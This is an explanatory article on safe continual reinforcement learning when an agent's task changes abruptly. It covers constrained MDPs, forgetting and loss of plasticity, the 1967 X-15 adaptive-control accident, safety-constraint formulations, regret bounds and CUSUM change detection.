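# Safe continual learning under abrupt changes of task

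## Why a sudden change of task makes a learning agent unsafe

Safe continual learning is the study of machines that keep learning after deployment and must stay within safety limits as they learn. The hardest case is abrupt change, such as when a walking robot loses a leg or a self-driving car trained in light traffic has to merge into dense, aggressive traffic. Until the machine adapts, it follows rules that prevented harm under the earlier conditions but may now cause it.

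Most research on this problem uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

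The standard model of this process is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, the probabilities *p* of reaching each next state from a given state and action (the dynamics), and the reward *r*. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards from every starting state *s*:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, r(s_i, a_i) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

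The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Reward alone makes a poor safety instrument, because enough of it can outweigh any amount of damage. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) therefore adds a separate score. Each step also produces one or more costs, numbers that record unsafe behaviour, and the designer sets a limit *d* on the expected sum of each:

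$$V_\pi^{C_j}(s) \le d_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, m$$

One example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner used in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026). Its state consists of 17 numbers for positions, angles and velocities, and its action consists of six joint torques. It earns reward for moving forward without large torques, and it incurs a cost of 1 on every step at which it runs faster than 3.2096 metres per second. If γ is 0.99, an agent that broke this speed limit at every step would have a total discounted cost of 100, so a cost limit of 5 would let it speed on roughly one step in twenty.

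An MDP and a CMDP both stay the same for ever. Coursey and colleagues drop that assumption and define a non-stationary constrained Markov decision process:

$$\left(S,\ A,\ \{p^{(\tau)}\},\ \{r^{(\tau)}\},\ \{C^{(\tau)}\},\ \{d^{(\tau)}\}\right)$$

The index τ stands for the task, a fixed combination of dynamics, reward, cost and cost limit. Changing any of the four changes the task, and the moment this happens is the change point. In the HalfCheetah benchmark, the task changes every million steps, when the experimenters remove or restore the front or back leg. The readings from a missing leg vanish, and torques sent to its joints do nothing.

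While the agent works on task τ, it seeks the policy with the most reward on τ, subject to two conditions:

$$V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s) \ge V_{\pi^*_\kappa}^{(\kappa)}(s) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every earlier task } \kappa$$

$$V_\pi^{C_j,(\kappa)}(s) \le d_j^{(\kappa)} \quad \text{for every earlier task and the current one}$$

The agent may do only slightly worse on an old task than the best policy it found there, within a tolerance ε, and it must respect the cost limits of every task so far, including the new one.

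Each condition in the definition applies to a policy as if a single task continued forever. The conditions therefore separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, but they don't limit how long the agent may take to find an acceptable one. A policy that met every limit just before a change point can violate one just after it, even if its weights haven't changed.

### Three phases after a change point

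The unnoticed phase lasts for the detection delay, which is the number of steps between the change point and the alarm. The old policy stays in full control throughout. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, describes the result as bursts of unsafe behaviour, which a good long-run average can easily hide. If the agent keeps training, its updates also mix experience from before and after the change as if it all described one task. Agents that adapt by taking their recent history as input, without changing their weights, have a similar problem. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that evidence in such a history can mislead after a change and become useful again if the old conditions return.

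An agent cannot detect some changes while it follows its current policy. In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) consider a machine with a weakened actuator (a motor or other moving part) that the current policy leaves idle. They call the fault dormant when the agent's observations follow the same probability distribution with the fault as without it. Observing for longer then doesn't help, so the agent has to move the idle actuator on purpose and measure the response. The fault does no harm until a new task requires that actuator, and by then the agent may have little time to recover.

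In the adjustment phase, the change has been detected but the agent has no suitable policy yet. To learn one, it must gain experience of the new task by taking actions whose effects it cannot yet predict. Doing nothing may be no safer, as with a car in moving traffic, so some designs hand control to a simple backup controller. Tomashevskiy argues that failures often occur because agents that would have adapted eventually do not recover safe behaviour in time. A change that one agent handles easily can therefore be dangerous for a slower learner. Changes can also come too fast for any agent. In Tomashevskiy's simulated motorway merge, the traffic pattern switches with probability one half at every step, so a pattern lasts two steps on average, and an agent that had to relearn its policy for each pattern would never finish.

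The unnoticed phase and the adjustment phase together make up the recovery period, which runs from the change point until the agent is back within its cost limit. Coursey and colleagues tell their agents when the task changes. This is reasonable for comparing learning methods, but it means their tests leave out the unnoticed phase, which a machine in service would usually go through.

In the settled phase, the agent stays within its safety limits on the new task, but the remaining dangers are hard to see. It may have lost its safe behaviour on the previous task, which people will notice only if that task returns. Its network may also have become slower to learn, which nobody will notice until the next change.

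### Kinds of change

A car tyre bursting is an abrupt change, while a tyre wearing down over two years is gradual drift. After an abrupt change, the policy may be badly wrong at once. Under drift, the policy is nearly right at every moment and small, steady corrections can keep it so, but it may slowly slide past a safety limit with no single event to trigger an alarm. Continual reinforcement learning has typically modelled change as a series of separate tasks with abrupt switches, according to *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026). That paper's own experiments study drift instead, using a hidden quantity that follows something like a noisy sine wave and alters the dynamics a little at a time.

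Which part of the task changes also matters. Ice on the road changes the dynamics, because the same turn of the wheel now moves the car differently. A new delivery address changes the goal and therefore the reward. A safety limit can also change. For example, a van driver may be allowed to brake hard twice per trip when carrying parcels but not at all when carrying glass. The cost is still hard braking, but the amount allowed drops to zero.

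These changes differ in whether and how the agent can detect them. New dynamics can make the next state stop matching the agent's predictions. A new goal may show only in the rewards, and a new definition of what counts as unsafe only in the costs. A new limit doesn't show in any of these, so somebody has to tell the agent about it.

Unfamiliar observations are a different problem from a change of task. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward of 10 for touching a certain object. If a different object appears that the robot should leave alone, the robot may act wrongly towards it, but its behaviour towards the original object is still correct. The guide calls this virtual drift. In real drift, touching the original object starts to bring punishment, so the robot sees exactly what it saw before but should now do the opposite.

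### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A neural network normally stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Training on a new task changes weights that an old task also depends on, so performance on the old task can collapse. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Coursey and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that returns to terrain it has crossed before and should not have to relearn how to drive there. If the rover has forgotten how to avoid tipping over, it could tip over while relearning and end the mission.

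A network that loses plasticity, its ability to learn something new, keeps its old skills but adapts too slowly or too little to the new task. This is the opposite of forgetting, and remedies for the two tend to conflict, since holding weights in place protects old behaviour but hinders new learning, while freeing them does the reverse. The same network can still forget its first task and become slow to learn its fifth. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), no single continual learning algorithm is likely to perform well in every environment.

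Under the definition above, forgetting makes the agent fail the conditions on earlier tasks, and lost plasticity makes it take longer to meet the conditions on the current one. Lost plasticity can also make an old safety measurement overstate what the agent can handle. Tomashevskiy estimates from training runs how large a change an agent can recover from in time, but explicitly does not treat this estimate as a measure of plasticity. If the network learned more slowly after a year in service, the estimate would be too high.

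### The loss of X-15 flight 3-65-97

Controllers that adjust themselves in operation are decades older than today's learning agents, and one contributed to a fatal accident. The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew from 1959 to 1968, at times to the edge of space. A small movement of its tail surfaces had a strong effect low in the atmosphere but almost none at the top of a high flight, where there was hardly any air. The third X-15 therefore carried an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, which set its own gains, meaning how much it moved the tail or rudder for each degree per second of rotation it had to correct.

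NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly at the edge of instability, then kept that oscillation below a preset size. The system raised the gain when the oscillation faded in thin air and lowered it when the oscillation grew in thick air. It did not learn in the modern sense, because it had no reward and built up no experience from which to improve.

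Major Michael Adams took the plane up on 15 November 1967. According to the timeline by Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the first fault came one minute after release from the carrier aircraft, at about 90,000 feet. Arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment sent noise through the electrical system for almost three minutes. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by Thompson and Welsh, explains that electrical noise can contain the frequency the gain changer used to measure oscillation, so the noise repeatedly drove the gains down. This would have mattered little at lower altitude, but above the atmosphere the plane steered with small rockets, which switched on automatically when the average gain reached 90 per cent and off when it fell to 60 per cent. With the gains low, the rockets stayed off for nearly all of the unpowered arc,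 and no cockpit signal showed the pilot that they were off.

The plane was 15 degrees off its heading at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, according to NASA's biography of the pilot, *Michael J. Adams*. Shortly afterward, Adams began to use the manual rocket control. Thompson and Welsh think Adams misread the display and turned the plane further the wrong way, until it was flying sideways and entered a spin.

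The plane came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, in a steep dive. Large commands and fast rotation had masked the signals that normally lower the gains, so every gain was at its maximum. The air was thickening quickly, so the gains should have dropped. But the horizontal tail surfaces began to swing back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, which kept the gain changer from reducing the pitch gain. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, Adams lost effective control of both. The plane broke up at about 60,000 feet, and Adams died.

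In NASA's accounts, the adaptive system was partly responsible for this. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the plane was destroyed by the loads from the final oscillation, which the system induced, and they note that engineers already knew it tended to oscillate near maximum gain. They trace the start of the trouble to other causes, namely the arcing experiment, which management had not required anyone to test under flight conditions, and the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to warn the pilot. They judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

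The biography follows the accident board, which attributed the drift in heading to distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. Thompson and Welsh do not blame the loss on the adaptive concept alone, since faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the last oscillation. But they say the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it should have worked despite such practical compromises.

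Both failures came from the signal that drove the adjustment. The system first mistook noise for oscillation and lowered the gains although air conditions did not call for it. Later, large commands hid the oscillation while the air was changing. The equivalents for a learning agent are a false alarm and a missed change. Switching to manual control left the adaptive system in the loop. According to Barshi and colleagues, the evidence indicates that Adams forgot to disengage it, and they think that doing so would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

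One crash is not enough to estimate an accident rate. The X-15's adaptive control system flew 65 times with few failures, and NASA's engineers considered it better than fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) identify the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

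### Three fields that grew up apart

Adaptive control, the field behind the MH-96, later concentrated on controllers with stability built into the design, after what *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) describes as sobering lessons about the trade-off between stability and performance. Traditional adaptive control methods need a model of known structure. Newer ones estimate the system's behaviour from data, but Coursey and colleagues observe that these methods have no mechanism for remembering earlier conditions and typically have to relearn them when they recur.

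Safe reinforcement learning developed around keeping agents within cost limits in environments that mostly stay fixed. Research on continual reinforcement learning has focused on forgetting and plasticity and largely left out safety constraints. Work combining the two is recent, and Coursey and colleagues found only a few studies. The earliest addressed learning safe control across several simple tasks but did not measure forgetting. When Coursey and colleagues compared existing methods, the methods generally failed to stay within the cost limits and retain old skills at the same time.

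## Setting the safety requirement and knowing what can be promised

Whether an agent counts as safe depends on what the safety limit applies to, as well as on what counts as unsafe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. For an agent whose task may change suddenly, the main choice is between limiting the expected cost of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), limiting the probability of a violation, and forbidding violations altogether.

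### Expected cost, probability or a hard limit

The standard CMDP limits expected cost, and most algorithms assume this form for convenience. Cost adds up over an episode as reward does, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and train on the difference as ordinary reward.

A limit on average cost lets good episodes offset bad ones. If the limit is 5 per episode, an agent can meet it with 99 episodes of zero cost and one of 500. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that even the best policy under such a limit can be unsafe on individual runs. The bursts of violations that follow a change point fit this pattern.

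A limit on probability suits harm that is done once it happens, such as a collision. It sets a cap ξ on the chance that the agent enters an unsafe state at any step *h* of the episode:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\,s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } h\,\right] \le \xi$$

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many robot specifications naturally limit the chance of any unsafe step in an episode, which is not equivalent to limiting expected cost. The chance of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number to 0.01 also limits the chance to 1%. But limiting the chance to 1% doesn't limit the expected number to 0.01. A robot that falls in 1% of episodes and then lies on the floor for 100 steps has a 1% chance of violation but averages one unsafe step per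 episode. To bring that average down to 0.01, it could fall only once in 10,000 episodes.

A designer can also limit the probability of violation separately at each step, so that earlier safe steps cannot offset later unsafe ones. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) builds this property into its definition of violation. A per-step limit restricts the agent on the first step after a change, when a limit on the whole episode may still allow a much riskier step. But small probabilities accumulate over many steps. If the steps are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 63%.

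A hard limit requires that the cost of every step stays at or below a fixed value with probability 1. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends it where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with car collisions, the attitude of an aircraft or the voltage in a power grid. Enforcing a hard limit takes an accurate model and reduces performance somewhat. Soft limits suit preferences, exploration in simulation and violations that the machine can recover from, such as running slightly too fast.

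An abrupt change can make an accurate model wrong, so a hard limit is hardest to guarantee after such a change, when it matters most. The review recommends a hard filter when the agent acts and soft penalties when it trains. An agent that learns in service does both at the same time, so it would need both the filter and the penalties. Coursey and colleagues chose soft limits for their benchmarks, and they note that hard limits would require an agent never to forget any safety-critical behaviour.

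### Whether violations during learning count

Methods based on soft constraints typically offer safety only in expectation and only after training has converged, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). That may be enough for a policy that a company trains in a simulator and then freezes. But when an agent relearns after deployment, a safety requirement that applies only after convergence would miss most of the danger.

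Some recent methods offer safety guarantees that apply during learning. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample a finite set of possible dynamics models and require the agent to satisfy its constraints under all of them at once. Under certain regularity conditions, this keeps the agent safe throughout learning with high probability. The guarantee would no longer be justified if a change took the true dynamics outside that set.

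The result of Mestres and colleagues also applies to a policy that starts out unsafe. Let *V*(θ) be the amount by which a policy with weights θ exceeds its limit. With high probability, after *t* updates:

$$V(\theta_t) \le \Pi_t\, V(\theta_0) + (1 - \Pi_t)\,\bar{c}, \qquad \Pi_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t-1}(1 - \alpha h_k)$$

The step sizes *h* and the constant α determine how fast the initial excess decays. The remainder *c̄* depends on errors in estimating the cost, and a designer can cancel it by tightening the limit by the same amount. The theorem concerns a fixed task, but after a change point the old policy is the kind of unsafe starting point it covers.

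The initial excess may shrink slowly. If α*h* is 0.01, it halves every 69 updates. Suppose that each episode's cost estimate lies between −1 and 1, the tolerated error is 0.1 and each update may fail with probability 0.001. The theorem then requires at least 1,659 episodes per update, and a second condition, which grows with the number of weights in the policy, usually requires far more. Halving the excess would therefore take over 114,000 episodes, during which the agent would be running an unsafe policy. Mestres and colleagues trained their policies in simulation before moving them to a humanoid robot and a small drone, so violations during training hurt nobody.

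Theorems that guarantee no violations in any episode generally assume a policy already known to be safe. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) starts from a policy that satisfies the safety limit by a margin, and the algorithm in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) switches between a safe policy and the one it is learning. In both cases, the safety constraint stays statistically the same. After a change of task, someone would have to show that the safe policy is still safe.

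### One limit for all tasks or one for each

Coursey and colleagues formally define safe continual learning so that each task has its own cost limit. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that changes during a drive. Separate limits also help when a task makes the usual limit impossible to meet. For example, a robot that has lost a leg may stumble more often whatever it does, and a limit that no policy can meet can't be used to choose between policies.

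A single limit for all tasks is easier to enforce because the agent doesn't have to know which task it faces. With separate limits, an agent that mistakes one task for another also applies the wrong limit. Looser limits for damaged machines are risky too, since a robot with three legs can hurt a bystander just as badly as one with four. An agent unsure of its task can apply the strictest limit among the tasks it might face, if it can meet that limit on all of them.

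### A violation budget

A violation budget estimates how many violations one change will cause and when in the recovery period they will occur. In an illustrative case, the old policy breaks the limit on 20% of steps after a change, and the alarm comes after 18 steps, a delay that depends on the detector and its settings. The agent then relearns for 5,000 steps and breaks the limit on 5% of them.

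| Period | Steps | Violation rate | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 18 | 20% | 3.6 |
| Relearning | 5,000 | 5% | 250 |
| Whole recovery | 5,018 | | 253.6 |

A perfect detector with no delay would prevent at most 3.6 of the 253.6 violations, or 1.4%. If a backup controller takes over at the alarm and runs the machine for the same 5,000 steps with a violation rate of 0.1%, those steps produce 5 violations instead of 250. The total falls to 8.6, and 42% of those occur in the 18 steps before the alarm. So detection helps only if the machine can do something safe when the alarm sounds, and a faster detector becomes worthwhile once the machine can do so.

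Whether 253.6 violations are acceptable depends on the type of limit. In a task that lasts a million steps, as in the HalfCheetah benchmark, they make up 0.025% of steps, so the agent would easily meet an average limit of 1%. But a designer who allowed at most 100 violations per change would have to bring the rate during relearning below 2%.

Under a hard limit, the agent has almost certainly failed before the alarm. Its chance of getting through 18 independent steps without a violation is 0.8 to the power of 18, or about 2%. Even if the alarm came after one step, it would be too late one time in five. An agent with a hard limit therefore needs protection that is already running when the change happens.

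### Bounds for tasks that keep changing

Theorists study a more general version of this calculation, in which the agent goes through *K* episodes of *H* steps each and the task may change between episodes. They measure lost reward by dynamic regret, which compares the agent with one that knows the best permissible policy for every episode in advance:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_k^{\pi_k^*} - V_k^{\pi_k}\right)$$

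Here π\*ₖ is the best policy that meets the limit in episode *k*, and πₖ is the policy the agent used. A bound is useful if it grows more slowly than *K*, because the average loss per episode then shrinks towards zero. Theorists also want the total violation to grow more slowly than *K*.

Without further assumptions no algorithm can guarantee low dynamic regret in the worst case, as *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes. The usual assumption is a variation budget *B*, which adds up the sizes of all changes in the reward *r*, the cost *c* and the dynamics *p*:

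$$B = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\max_{s,a}|r_{k,h} - r_{k+1,h}| + \max_{s,a}|c_{k,h} - c_{k+1,h}| + \max_{s,a}\|p_{k,h} - p_{k+1,h}\|_1\right)$$

One jump of size 1 uses as much of this budget as a thousand changes of size 0.001. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) also considers environments with a limited number of switches. This measure ignores the size of each switch, so a burst tyre counts the same as a trivial change.

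*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) gave the first such bounds for CMDPs in which dynamics, reward and cost can all change. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) then gave algorithms that don't need a model of the dynamics, some of which also work without being given the budget. The table shows only how the bounds grow with *K* and *B*, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. "Linear" means that rewards, costs and dynamics are linear in known features of each state and action.

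| Result | Regret | Total violation | What the agent must know about change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, strictly safe policy exists | K^(2/3) B^(1/3) | K^(2/3) B^(1/3) | Total budget |
| Ding and Lavaei, no such policy needed | K^(2/3) B^(1/3) to K^(3/4) B^(1/3) | K^(5/6) B^(1/3) to K^(3/4) B^(1/3) | Total budget, and the constraint's budget for each block of episodes |
| Wei and colleagues, finite number of states | K^(4/5) B^(1/3) | 0 for very large K | Total budget |
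| Wei and colleagues, finite number of states | K^(8/9) B^(1/3) | 0 for very large K | Nothing |
| Wei and colleagues, linear | K^(3/4) B^(1/4) | Same order, or 0 for large K | Total budget |
| Wei and colleagues, linear | K^(7/8) B^(1/4) | Same order, or 0 for large K | Nothing |

In the first row, every episode must have a strictly safe policy, meaning one that beats the limit by some fixed margin. Ding and Lavaei's bounds are inversely proportional to this margin, which the agent has to know. Their *B* also includes how much the best policy changes. All of Wei and colleagues' results also assume that a strictly safe policy exists. In the second row, the designer can accept more regret for less violation, or the reverse.

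If the task stays constant except for *S* jumps, the budget is at most of order *SH*. Ding and Lavaei's bounds then grow with the cube root of *S*, so eight times as many jumps would double them. The bounds don't restrict when violations occur, so all of them could come right after the jumps.

Their algorithm resets the policy to uniformly random actions on a fixed schedule, without trying to detect jumps, and regularly discards old experience. With a million episodes, a combined budget of 125 and a strictly safe policy, the formula gives a reset every 400 episodes. The theorem's total includes the effect of these resets, but a real walking robot might fall over at each one.

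Large jumps cause a different problem for the first algorithm of Wei and colleagues. It divides the episodes into blocks and assumes that no block contains more than an even share of the total budget *B*. A single jump puts a large change into one block, so the designer would have to declare a budget big enough for every block to contain such a jump. For a jump of fixed size, *B* then has to grow at least as fast as *K* to the power of 1.2, so the regret bound exceeds *K* and gives no useful guarantee. Their linear algorithm avoids this assumption.

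The condition "for very large *K*" is also severe. For a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a safety margin of 1, the first theorem requires more than 10^50 episodes, so it gives no assurance on any realistic timescale. Constants in such proofs are often loose, though, and in a simulated grid world the algorithm quickly learned a good policy that met the constraint, while two older methods did not.

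### Safe episodes that hide unsafe ones

Zero violation in these theorems does not mean that every episode is safe. Wei and colleagues add up the expected shortfall over all episodes, and an episode with room to spare cancels an unsafe one. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, give a simple example. A policy scores +1 in an unsafe episode and −1 in a safe one. If half of the *K* episodes are unsafe, the net violation is zero. The stricter measure sums only the excess and comes to *K*/2:

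$$\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k\right]^+ = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[d_k\right]^+ = \frac{K}{2}$$

The superscript plus replaces negative values with zero. Ding and Lavaei defend the net measure for supply chains and energy systems, where supply and demand need to balance only in the long run. The net measure makes little sense for physical harm, because avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash, as Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*.

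Even the stricter sum uses the expected cost of a whole episode, so careful steps can still offset a very unsafe step in the same episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* avoids this by counting the excess at each step.

Stradi and colleagues proved that both regret and the stricter violation can stay within order √*T* + *C* over *T* episodes, whether or not the agent knows *C*. The quantity *C* measures how far the environment strays from a single fixed one. For costs it is:

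$$C_G = \min_{g}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\mathbb{E}[g_t] - g\right\|_1$$

Rewards have a matching formula, and *C* is the larger of the two values. If heavy rain shifts the costs by an amount *D* for 100 episodes, it adds at most 100*D* to *C*. If the same shift starts halfway through and is permanent, *C* becomes *DT*/2, because no single fixed environment is close to both halves. The bound then allows violations to continue at a constant rate for ever. A variation budget would count the permanent shift only once, so it describes lasting changes of task much better. Stradi and colleagues also assume fixed dynamics, which excludes cases such as a robot losing a leg.

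*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) points out that the safety guarantee from this type of bound can also fail when the safety constraint never changes, because *C* can grow in proportion to *T* if only the rewards vary arbitrarily. The paper therefore calls for bounds that worsen only when the constraint itself changes.

### Arbitrary change

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee both low regret and low violation if the constraints may change arbitrarily. Their proof uses a repeated game between a learner and an opponent called Nature. With driving labels added for illustration, the payoffs are:

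| | Clear road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost 1 |
| Drive slowly | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

The driver's average cost must not exceed zero. If the road was icy in at most half of the rounds, driving fast throughout would have met this limit and earned 1 per round. If it was icy in every round, the driver had to go slowly at least half the time and could earn at most 0 per round on average.

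Nature keeps the road icy until the driver's share of fast rounds falls to three quarters or less, then clears it for as many rounds as the ice lasted, and starts again. If the driver keeps going fast, the ice never ends and the driver breaks the limit. If the driver slows down, only half the rounds have been icy by the end of the clear spell, so driving fast throughout would have stayed within the limit. By then the driver has gone fast in at most 7/8 of the rounds and so has earned at most 7/8 per round, compared with 1 for the best policy in hindsight. Because the cycle repeats forever, this gap never closes.

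The driver's problem is not knowing how long the ice will last. The proof rules out respecting the limit while earning as much as the best fixed policy whose costs balance out over the whole run. The driver can still be safe, since driving slowly always respects the limit. Mannor and colleagues also worked out what reward a learner can guarantee, which in this game is 1/2 per round when half of the rounds have ice. The game has only one state, and *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) notes that this setting is easier than a full CMDP.

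Later researchers avoided this result by changing the comparison. As *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) recounts, they compared the learner only with actions that meet the constraint in every round. In the driving game this leaves only driving slowly, so a slow driver has no regret. Zhu and colleagues used this comparison for CMDPs whose costs change arbitrarily and bounded both regret and the stricter violation by order √*K*. Their algorithm needs no known safe policy, but assumes fixed dynamics and learns after each episode what every action would have cost in every state. A car in traffic learns only the cost of what it did. The comparison also gets weaker as tasks differ more, because fewer policies are safe on all of them and the best of those may be very cautious.

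Other recent theory allows arbitrary changes in the reward but not in the safety costs. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) bounds regret and violation by order *K*^(3/4) in this setting. That would cover a delivery robot with a new destination, unless the new route has different safety costs.

*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) guarantees zero violation in every round by assuming that the constraint changes slowly. It studies a simpler problem without states. A learner picks an action *x* each round, and the action is safe if *g*ₜ(*x*) ≤ 0, but the learner sees *g*ₜ only after choosing. If *g* changes by at most δ between rounds, any action with *g*ₜ₋₁(*x*) ≤ −δ in the previous round is certain to be safe in the current one. The learner therefore needs one known safe action to start with, and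 then always keeps a margin of δ.

This argument fails if an abrupt change is larger than the margin, and Hamoud and colleagues say that safety may then be impossible to guarantee. A wider margin protects against larger jumps, but the agent then gives up reward in every round, even when no jump comes. If no action leaves enough room for the jump, this method cannot guarantee zero violation.

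## Detecting that the task has changed

A safety margin protects only against jumps smaller than the margin. After a larger jump, the agent must detect the change before it can respond. Statisticians have long studied this problem as quickest change detection. Readings arrive one at a time, and their probability distribution changes at an unknown moment. The detector should raise an alarm soon after the change, with few false alarms before it. These aims conflict because requiring less evidence makes detection faster but also causes more false alarms.

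### The CUSUM test

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954, and many detectors for learning agents still build on it. For an agent, each reading consists of the next state and the reward that follow an action. The basic test needs two probability distributions for these readings, *p*₀ for the old task and *p*₁ for the new one. At every step it computes the log-likelihood ratio:

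$$L_t = \log \frac{p_1(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{p_0(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

The ratio is positive if the new task explains the reading better and negative if the old one does. The test then adds it to a running sum that cannot fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + L_t), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The detector raises an alarm when *W* first exceeds a threshold *h*. Without the floor at zero, *W* would fall far below zero during a long period without a change, and would then take longer to reach *h* after a change.

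Suppose the reading is a prediction error in units of its standard deviation, with an average of 0 before the change and 1 after it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, *L* is the error minus ½. Errors of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 then give *L* values of −0.3, −0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.1, and *W* values of 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3.

The false alarm rate *a* is one divided by the average number of steps to an alarm when no change ever comes. Setting *h* = |log *a*|, with natural logarithms, keeps the rate at or below *a*. After a change, the average of *L* equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) of the new distribution from the old, a standard measure of how different they are. The sum therefore has to climb a height of |log *a*| at an average speed of KL per step:

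$$\text{worst expected delay} \approx \frac{|\log a|}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

"Worst" refers to the least favourable moment for the change. The result is still an average over runs, so individual alarms can come later, and the approximation is accurate only when false alarms are rare. For a shift in the average of a normally distributed reading, KL is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, which gives these delays:

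| Shift (standard deviations) | KL | Delay with one false alarm per 10,000 steps | Delay with one per 864,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 steps | 7 steps |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 steps | 27 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 steps | 109 steps |
| 0.14 | 0.01 | 921 steps | 1,367 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 steps | 2,734 steps |

If an agent acts ten times a second, an average of one false alarm every 10,000 steps means one about every 17 minutes, or 86 a day. Reducing that to one a day delays detection by about 9 steps (0.9 seconds) if the KL divergence is 0.5, or about 446 steps (45 seconds) if it is 0.01.

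No test can improve much on these figures. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), the formula is also a lower limit on the delay of any test as false alarms become very rare. Faster detection therefore requires either more false alarms or less noisy readings. If a better sensor halves the noise, a shift of one standard deviation becomes a shift of two, and the delay falls from 18 steps to 5.

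Single runs can give a misleading impression of a detector. Xie and colleagues simulate a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at step 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes only 60 steps after the shift, while a threshold of 1 gives a false alarm at step 112. But a threshold of 2 guarantees only that false alarms average no more than one every seven steps. For a guarantee of one every 10,000 steps, the formula gives a detection delay of 1,842 steps.

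### When the new task is unknown

A designer can rarely specify *p*₁ in advance, and a wrong guess can disable the test. In the example above, the test expects a shift of one standard deviation and adds the error minus ½ at each step. If the real shift is half a standard deviation, the amount added averages zero, and an alarm comes only by chance. A test built for the smaller shift would take about 74 steps to raise an alarm. *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM* (Cooper and Meyn, 2024) analyses the loss from a wrong guess in general and shows how to choose the best *L* from a limited family when the exact ratio is unavailable.

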